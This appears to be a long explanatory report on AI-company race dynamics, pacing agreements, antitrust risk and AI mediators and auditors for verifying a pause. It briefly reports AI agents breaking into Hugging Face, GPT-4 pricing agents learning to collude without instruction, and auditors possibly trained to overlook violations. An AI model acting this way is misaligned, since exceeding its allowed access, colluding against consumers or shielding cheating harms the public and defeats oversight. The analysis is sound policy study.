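*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Amodei had written that parts of the second step would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for conspiring to slow the improvement of their products. The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

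By early December, the first step had made the most progress. Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The evaluators would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. For the second step, companies had approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration had dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what AI legislation would follow.

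### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention. At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

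There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, either rises or stays constant as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay risky until safety catches up.

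A company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits rise when both advance. The companies discount future profits at rate *r*.

If we take one unit of time in the paper's numerical example to be ten years, full-speed progress adds 20% a year to a company's own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. Each company's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety.

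Profits that grow at rate *x* and face a constant annual hazard *h* are worth 1/(0.30 + *h* − *x*) years of current profit. Pacing carries no hazard, so it is worth 1/0.25, or 4 years of profit. Racing with a hazard of 9% is worth 1/0.29, or about 3.45. Both companies would therefore rather pace. In a real race the hazard would probably climb as the frontier pulled away from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh define an effective hazard, λ, as the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Starting level with each other and with safety, both companies prefer pacing if

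λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the companies give up by pacing together, which is 5% a year in the example.

But each company also has to consider what happens if it slows down and its rival does not. Its own progress then adds 10% instead of 20%, while its rival's still takes away 10%. Its profits stop growing and are worth 1/0.30, or about 3.33 years, if there is no hazard. A leader can enjoy that safety only until its rival overtakes it, but the comparison shows whether even a short spell of restraint is worthwhile. It is when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 10% a year here. With the two cutoffs at 5% and 10%, the model has three regions:

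| Effective hazard per year | Both race | One slows alone | Both pace | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.17 | 3.33 | 4.00 | Racing only |
| 9% | 3.45 | 3.33 | 4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 13% | 3.03 | 3.33 | 4.00 | Pacing only |

When risk is low, each company does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies earn more by racing than they would by pacing together. When risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the situation works like the trust dilemma. When risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will.

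In the middle region, the companies can sustain pacing without signing an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, each company can pace as long as the other does and race forever if either stops pacing. The threat to race is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium.

### Where a mediator would matter

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss negotiation tools, but their model suggests that a tool that only aligns the companies' expectations would matter in the middle of their three regions. At an effective hazard of 9%, which falls in that region, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At 4%, both companies would race even if an AI mediator convinced each that the other would pace. At 13%, a leader has reason to slow down without any assurance about the other company.

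One of the paper's examples shows that a leader might need little assurance that its rival will also slow down. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a lead of one year's full-speed progress. If it slows to the pace of safety progress, its rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit if the rival then slows down too and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing, compared with 3.45 for racing from the start. The leader would therefore slow down if it put the chance of the rival doing the same above about 17%.

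The answer changes if the hazard is a constant 6%, which is still in the middle region. Racing is then worth 3.85 to the leader, while slowing down is worth 3.70 even if its rival is certain to slow down too, because the leader gives up its lead. The companies therefore need a deal in which the follower compensates the leader. The leader would lose about 0.15 years of its profits by slowing down, and the follower would gain more than four times that amount, so a mediator could find a payment that left both better off. But a competition authority would see a company paying a stronger rival to hold back its product.

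The high-risk region may also be less safe than the table suggests. Two companies that are exactly level can both keep racing at any level of risk if each expects the other to continue, because if only one slows down, the other still advances the frontier just as far. A mediator could therefore make a difference in that region too.

Delay makes restraint harder. Suppose the hazard is a flat 9% whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold, and two equal companies are already above it. Both must stop completely and wait for safety to catch up, with the danger still present. If that takes more than about 15 months, each would do better if both kept racing. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers both cutoffs. If safety moved at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%.

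The thresholds are high for companies whose profits are growing fast. If racing would raise the annual growth rate from 50% to 100%, the effective hazard would have to reach 50% a year before pacing became more profitable than racing, and the companies would have to discount the future very steeply for the model to apply. The thresholds are high partly because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

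Searching for the best deal between the companies could even reduce safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a company's own progress is profitable at a rate above the discount rate and the hazard combined, there is an equilibrium in which the two companies take turns at risky development and both gain more than they would from steady pacing. An AI mediator told to maximise the companies' gains might well propose this arrangement, which would expose the public to a risk that steady pacing avoids.

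### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming a lag *L* before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to earn money and create risk. A company that breaks the agreement can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. It gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

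If pacing is worth more than racing and the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if cheating is discovered within a certain time. In the example, that limit is about ten and a half months with a flat hazard of 6%. With a flat hazard of 9%, it is about six years, because the race that follows discovery would hurt the cheat much more. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

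Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and they suggest embedded evaluators as a way to do it. This works only if the rival learns what the evaluator finds. An evaluator who reports a dangerous model only to its developer, or to a government that keeps the finding secret, does not shorten the rival's lag. Companies are unlikely to want to show competitors their research, but an AI auditor could confirm that a company has no internal model above an agreed level without revealing anything else.

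The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample because, according to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model. If internal models are dangerous even before deployment, evaluators are needed for safety as well as for trust.

### If stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, makes different assumptions. In its model, two companies advance at full speed until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the risk ends when both have stopped.

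If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends, because neither continues once the hazard outweighs the profit from advancing while its rival stands still. With the profit rates from the example above, the paper's two bounds meet, and the race ends when the hazard reaches 20% a year. If the companies could make a binding joint decision, they would stop at 10%, since joint progress adds only 10% to each company's profits. Transparency therefore prevents an endless race but leaves them with twice the hazard they would choose together. To stop earlier, they would need a penalty from outside, because a company that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival by racing again.

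The outcome is much worse when companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A company that stops may then gain nothing, because its rival will not learn of it in time to respond. In some equilibria neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain. With fast enough monitoring, both always stop eventually, although each would prefer to stop second. The average overshoot is then roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

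The outcome also depends on what each company believes about its rival. Fudenberg and Koh consider two rational companies that would prefer to stop immediately if both did, but each thinks the other might be a reckless type that never stops. When trust that the rival is rational is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the companies might stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, the chance that two rational companies race forever becomes very small, falling about a hundredfold when the odds of facing a reckless rival fall tenfold.

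Faster monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, but if both wait, neither stops. A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, while a larger improvement restores it. A monitoring tool could be worse than the arrangement it replaces if it is good enough that companies lose little by waiting, but too slow to make stopping safe.

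### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Companies in both models are free to agree to slow down. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or *per se*, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

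Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, and that a good safety reason would then probably not make it lawful. The companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, which is the part of pacing that doesn't require them to trust each other.

Safety may not be a defence under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work could endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, but it was not written for companies that agree to do less research. It guarantees that joint research agreements are judged under the rule of reason, and limits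 damages if the companies have notified the authorities.

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. They could seek an exception under the same article if their agreement brought progress from which consumers got a fair share, restricted no more than necessary and preserved competition. It is uncertain whether avoiding a catastrophe counts as such progress, and a company would have to support its case with evidence about risks that have not yet materialised.

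A company may still slow down alone and hope that others will follow. In a case about the price of text messages, which the law firm Duane Morris quotes, Judge Richard Posner wrote that a company may raise its price expecting competitors to do the same, as long as they do not communicate about it. In the middle region of the model, however, companies need to know that others will slow down if they do. An AI mediator that tells them so is a channel of communication between competitors, and its records could become evidence of an agreement.

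The consumers' lawsuit shows how this could happen even without a mediator. The complaint presents Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. It cites the discussion of a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk. The consumers want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

### Exemptions and who would gain from them

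Amodei's waiver is the most obvious solution, and some senators had already tried a version of it. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued in September, and antitrust experts were still debating the idea in November.

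Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. The Department of Justice can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One contributor pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Miller similarly argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

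A review letter would give less protection than it seems to, because it does not bind private plaintiffs like the four consumers. It might be enough for sharing test results, but an explicit limit on the pace of development would be much safer legally if a regulator imposed it, since the companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement. Amodei calls regulating all the leading US companies the most effective method, because it also covers those that refuse to cooperate.

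Critics see both regulation and an antitrust waiver as ways for the leading companies to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks why the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and smaller companies raised similar objections, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

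The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the charge in most detail, arguing that new companies could not afford the regulations and that the evaluators are too close to Anthropic. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's co-founders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Given these ties, a rival asked to trust an evaluator's findings would have good reason to want a say in choosing the evaluator, though the ties do not show that any evaluator has been lenient.

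Fudenberg and Koh's model only partly addresses the critics' concerns. In the model, companies gain from pacing because they avoid disaster, but their profits grow more slowly than in a race, and the leader lets its rival catch up. However, the model does not include newcomers or customers, so it cannot show what happens when two established companies slow down and keep everyone else out.

Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework meant for the largest developers. According to Baker Botts, it covers a company with very large models if the company's annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt most newcomers and let them keep advancing towards the frontier while the leaders waited, so the limits would eventually have to cover any newcomer that got close. The objection that limits protect incumbents is therefore strongest against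 rules that depend on a company's size or on expensive compliance, and weaker against a capability limit that applies to everyone who reaches it.

### Machines that learn to collude

The skills that make a slowdown work can also help companies collude against the public. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues put simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market and let them learn by trial and error. The algorithms learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude and they could not send each other messages. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

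Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that language models can do something similar. They instructed pricing agents built on GPT-4 to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Both experiments used simulated markets, which are much simpler than real ones, but a study of German petrol stations offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It found that, in places with two competitors, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software.

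Each agent in these experiments holds back as long as its rival does, and retaliates if the rival stops holding back. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing in much the same way. An AI delegate that could maintain a pause this way could also keep prices high or divide customers with a rival's delegate. It might do so because it was told to maximise profit and found that this worked.

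The law may also wrongly treat companies that openly agree to slow down for safety more harshly than agents that arrive at high prices without communicating. The companies risk being sued, while under Posner's reasoning the agents may not have made an agreement. Plaintiffs are testing the limits of this reasoning, and Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that lawsuits over algorithmic pricing are spreading across several sectors.

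A regulator could reduce the danger by limiting what a mediator for AI companies may pass on. It might allow the mediator to share capability levels and safety results but not prices or customer information, and inspect the records afterwards. These measures would help catch a mediator that had started running a cartel, but not delegates that learned to collude only by watching what the other company did.

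## When rivals know more about each other: models in which information raises risk

An AI auditor can reveal progress that a company would otherwise hide, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this makes it easier for rivals to keep to a slower pace. But each company also learns from the auditor's report how close the race is, and in a close race a company can win by taking fewer safety precautions. Most negotiation tools reveal similar information. An AI mediator may keep both sides' figures secret, but the terms it proposes can reveal them. If a company insists on a large payment before it will pause, its rival can guess that the company is ahead.

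*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of this danger, and later work on AI races has built on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish their AIs.

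A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

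(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The paper gives the same rule for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can win with a safety level of at most 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, it would lose, because the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5 and would prefer that to the 0.4 it gets from losing.

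Enmity depends partly on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. A team that expects it to kill everyone should mind a rival's safe victory much less. When enmity, *e*, falls to 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough for full safety. But two exactly equal teams take no precautions, however mild their enmity, because whichever is slightly more careful loses.

### What the teams know

To compare different states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. When μ is high, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

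In the first case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If two teams have the same safety level *s* and one lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *se*ε/μ. Its expected loss is ε/2, because it already had an even chance of winning and would now win less safely. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(2*e*), so both teams choose that level, or full safety if μ/(2*e*) is above 1.

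In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. In the third case, capabilities are public and the rule derived above applies.

For two teams, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
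|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. The fourth row is an exception to that claim, and the paper acknowledges that exceptions occur when enmity and μ are both low.

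The effect of disclosure depends on what the teams find out. Suppose *e* = 1, μ = 2, and the two capabilities are 1.9 and 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If an auditor reveals both numbers, the stronger team learns that its lead is only 0.3 and cuts its safety to 0.3. The risk rises from 5% to 70%. But if the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the stronger team learns that its lead is 0.5 and raises its safety to 0.5, and the risk falls from 70% to 50%.

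Risk is high under secrecy only when both teams are weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins, whereas under disclosure the teams need only be close in capability. As μ grows, pairs of weak teams become rare much faster than closely matched pairs, so the relative gap between the last two columns widens when *e* is 1.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weak competitors gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' position in the race and their opponents' behaviour affected how often they chose unsafe development. However, these findings came from exploratory analyses, and the experiment studied risks that fell on the player who took them, not on everyone.

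The AI race has more than two serious competitors, which raises the risks. With five teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. Disclosure no longer makes much difference, because nearly every team is already cutting corners.

### A deal and a disclosure in the same negotiation

A negotiation tool can change both *e* and what the parties know, and the two changes may pull in opposite directions.

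Suppose an AI mediator persuades two companies with *e* = 1 to agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. The loser of a safe race then gets half as much as the winner, which has the same effect on their choices as lowering *e* to 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the risk falls from 70% to 40%. If the companies began by knowing only their own capabilities, the average risks for μ = 2 are:

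| | Capabilities stay private | Capabilities become public |
|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 33% | 42% |
| **Deal to share the prize** | 19% | 23% |

A deal that leaks both sides' capabilities is still much better than no deal. The worst outcome is a negotiation that fails after the companies have shown each other their capabilities. With μ = 1, however, the risk without a deal is 67% whether or not capabilities become public. With a deal, the risk is 56% if capabilities stay private and 42%, the lowest of the four cases, if they become public.

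This is a reason to settle how to share the gains before revealing who is ahead. If capabilities will later become public, a company that doesn't know its position expects a payoff of 0.39 with the deal and 0.29 without it, so both companies should sign. But a leader that learns its lead is more than two thirds of a unit would do better without the deal. When μ is 2, the lead is this wide in four races out of nine, though these are also the safer races, in which the risk without a deal is below a third.

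In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a similar arrangement within Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If they value the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize reduces *e* from 1 to 0.5. If they value a donated dollar half as much as a dollar of profit, *e* falls only to 0.67, and the risk at a lead of 0.3 is 55%. If they consider the donations worthless, the pledge does not improve safety.

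Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. This is probably partly because the winner would rather donate to a cause it likes than pay its rival. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that companies couldn't leave the sacrifice to others. The winner might still not pay, because, as Bova and colleagues point out, a company with a huge windfall might also have the power to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. This is another instance of the commitment problem.

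### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but allow the weaker side to win. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by *k*, it wins with probability

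1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state with an advantage of 0.3 wins 65% of the time if *m* is 2, 86% if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model.

Decisiveness has a large effect on safety when rivals are close. If two states are equally capable and know it, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), or full safety if this is above 1. With *e* = 0.9, they take no risk when *m* is 2, but the risk of disaster is 56% when *m* is 5 and 78% when *m* is 10. In the earlier model, disaster was certain.

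Whether disclosure raises risk therefore depends on *m*. For *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Disclosure is dangerous mainly because it shows some rivals that they are close. As *m* falls and luck plays a larger part, these rivals gain little from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. The danger under secrecy comes mainly from states that know they are weak, which change their behaviour more slowly.

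The reversal is more striking than the size of the effect. At these same values, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of 49.5% with either kind of information. In this example, disclosure does noticeable harm only over a middle range, where the race is decisive but not perfectly so. The threshold of 6 depends on the values of *e* and μ.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and secrecy and spending increased. If AI follows the same course, exchanging capability data could be harmless or helpful early on but dangerous near the end. It is hard to say how decisive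 the AI race is today. A small lead matters a lot if more computing power reliably produces a better system, but less if the next advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe cases in which information seems to have changed the course of a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the Soviet Union had good reason not to reveal its weakness, and an auditor would have been useful only if Khrushchev had agreed to let it in.

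The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, gave public proof of Soviet progress and intensified competition, whereas disclosure might have eased the missile race. President Eisenhower responded to the launch by giving priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These examples show that information can either intensify or ease a race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, so the examples are not evidence of which effect is more common. The satellite race also lacked the shared danger that makes cutting corners so harmful in the model.

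The same worry arises in discussions of what AI companies should publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. The paper still recommends disclosure about internal models because outsiders need this information to judge what those models can do.

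In one extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the losing side's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so both states become more careless. With *e* = 0.9 and both sides contributing equally to the danger, states that know neither side's capability choose only 55% of the safety they would otherwise have chosen, unless they were already choosing maximum safety. This extension probably applies to AI companies, as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing suggests.

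### Why transparency helps in other models

Fudenberg and Koh want companies to reveal their internal progress, even though information can make a race more dangerous. In their model, companies move repeatedly and can respond to what they see, whereas in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once, at the same time as its rival. Knowing the rival's capability helps a team work out how far to cut its precautions. But the team can't reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one, because the race is over by the time it learns what the rival did.

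Adding the chance of a response to Armstrong and colleagues' model can make a safety agreement hold. Suppose two equally capable teams with *e* = 1 agree on full safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so the agreement is worth 0.5 to each. A team that trims its precautions very slightly is sure to win and gets almost 1, so the agreement collapses in the one-off game. Now suppose that, with probability *q*, the other team notices in time and cuts its own precautions, and the two undercut each other until neither has any, leaving both with a payoff of 0. Cheating is then worth about 1 − *q*, so the agreement holds if *q* is at least one half.

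Sharing the gains and monitoring work much better together than either does alone. The threat of a response does not deter a party that has nothing to lose. If one team has a lead of 0.3 and both adopt full safety, the laggard is certain to lose and gets 0. It also gets 0 if it cheats and the leader catches it, so it will cheat unless the leader is certain to notice. Under the deal that gives the loser a third of the prize, the laggard gets 0.33 if it keeps the agreement, about 0.47 if it cheats and the leader does not respond, and 0.2 if the leader does. It therefore keeps the agreement when the chance of a response is at least one half. The risk of disaster then falls to zero, compared with 40% for the same deal when nobody can respond.

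Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In a one-off race, neither could make his restraint depend on what the other did.

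The models also differ in what the parties learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they learn who is stronger, but to keep an agreement they mainly need to know whether the other side is complying. An AI auditor that reported only whether a company had kept its training runs below an agreed limit would let a rival respond to a breach without learning exactly how close the race is. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap between two states would make a moratorium stable in more situations, which supports this kind of limited report. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can also damage the trust an agreement needs.

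Disclosing capabilities only when it is safe to do so would be harder. An auditor might promise to compare two companies and report the result only if one is far ahead, since a wide gap usually reduces the danger. But each company would then take silence to mean that the race is close, which is the information the auditor was supposed to protect.

Some agreements depend on who is ahead and by how much. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard promises not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap, so the parties need a fair idea of how far apart they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also models risky technology races. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wide gap is riskier than a narrow one when the rivals are bitter enemies,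 which is the reverse of the pattern in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most near the end of a race. At that stage, an auditor that has been helping two rivals trust each other could do harm by telling them they are equally advanced.

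## Cheaper monitoring of a pause between two countries

If the United States and China paused AI development, each would want to know that the other had stopped, and to learn of any cheating early enough to respond. Human inspectors could do part of this, but they would be slow and expensive, and neither government would want a rival's officials reading its most valuable research. An AI auditor might cost less and reveal less, since it can report only whether each side is keeping the agreement.

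### How an AI audit would run

Suppose the two countries agree to keep every training run below a certain size. In the design that Forethought sketched alongside its AI mediators, the countries choose an auditor together and write down the questions it may answer, such as whether any run in a given set of data centres exceeded the limit between January and June. The country under inspection gives the auditor its confidential records. The auditor considers which explanations fit the records, including ones in which the country has cheated, and searches for evidence that would tell them apart. It can also ask for files that seem to be missing.

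The auditor then sends both countries the same report, which answers the agreed questions and describes how good the auditor's access was and any apparent attempts to distort its conclusions. Finally, the auditor's operator deletes the data.

The statement about access can matter as much as the answers. Suppose one country thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating. The auditor never raises a false alarm, and it finds nine out of ten violations if it sees all the records. A clean report would then lower the country's estimate to about 2%. If the auditor saw only half the records, and a violation was equally likely to be in either half, a clean report would lower the estimate only to about 12%.

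Forethought considers this one of its hardest tools to build, because a useful auditor would have to be extremely reliable. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, or with companies that want to show their goods are ethically sourced without naming their suppliers. Another early project would test whether an auditor can tell a real organisation's records from fake ones. Even if an auditor succeeded at all of this, its opponents would have been much weaker than a government determined to deceive it.

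### Trusting the auditor

The inspected country must trust the auditor not to leak its records, and the other country must trust the auditor's report to be accurate. Both kinds of trust depend on who made the auditor, how they trained it and what hardware it runs on. As with a mediator, neither side would readily accept an auditor built by the other's companies, which might have trained it to overlook certain violations. Current methods of examining a model could not rule this out. Even an honest model could leak secrets if it ran on a compromised machine, or make mistakes in situations its training did not cover.

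Some of the hardware exists in a basic form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure areas on Nvidia's AI chips that could run only code that both parties had approved, while hiding each party's data from the other. The same technology could help confirm that the model being examined is the one its owner actually uses. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

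Aarne and Petrie propose building verification processors into AI chips and discuss how rival blocs might come to trust them. An international team could review an existing design, but a suspicious government might still worry about hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rivals could instead design the hardware together and make one another justify every choice.

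If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own processor, and every chip would carry both. The chip would lock whenever the two gave different outputs, so neither bloc could use a secret flaw in its own processor undetected. Aarne and Petrie think this would be affordable if, for example, it raised the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the price of the chip. The blocs would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

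This method would be harder to apply to the AI auditor itself. Two processors built to the same specification should give identical outputs, so any difference is a warning. Two AI auditors could reach different conclusions about ambiguous records even if neither had been compromised, and if one came from each side, each country would have to let its rival's system read its secrets. An auditor that the two countries trained together might be more acceptable, but they would have to cooperate closely to build it.

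### A pause with a clock

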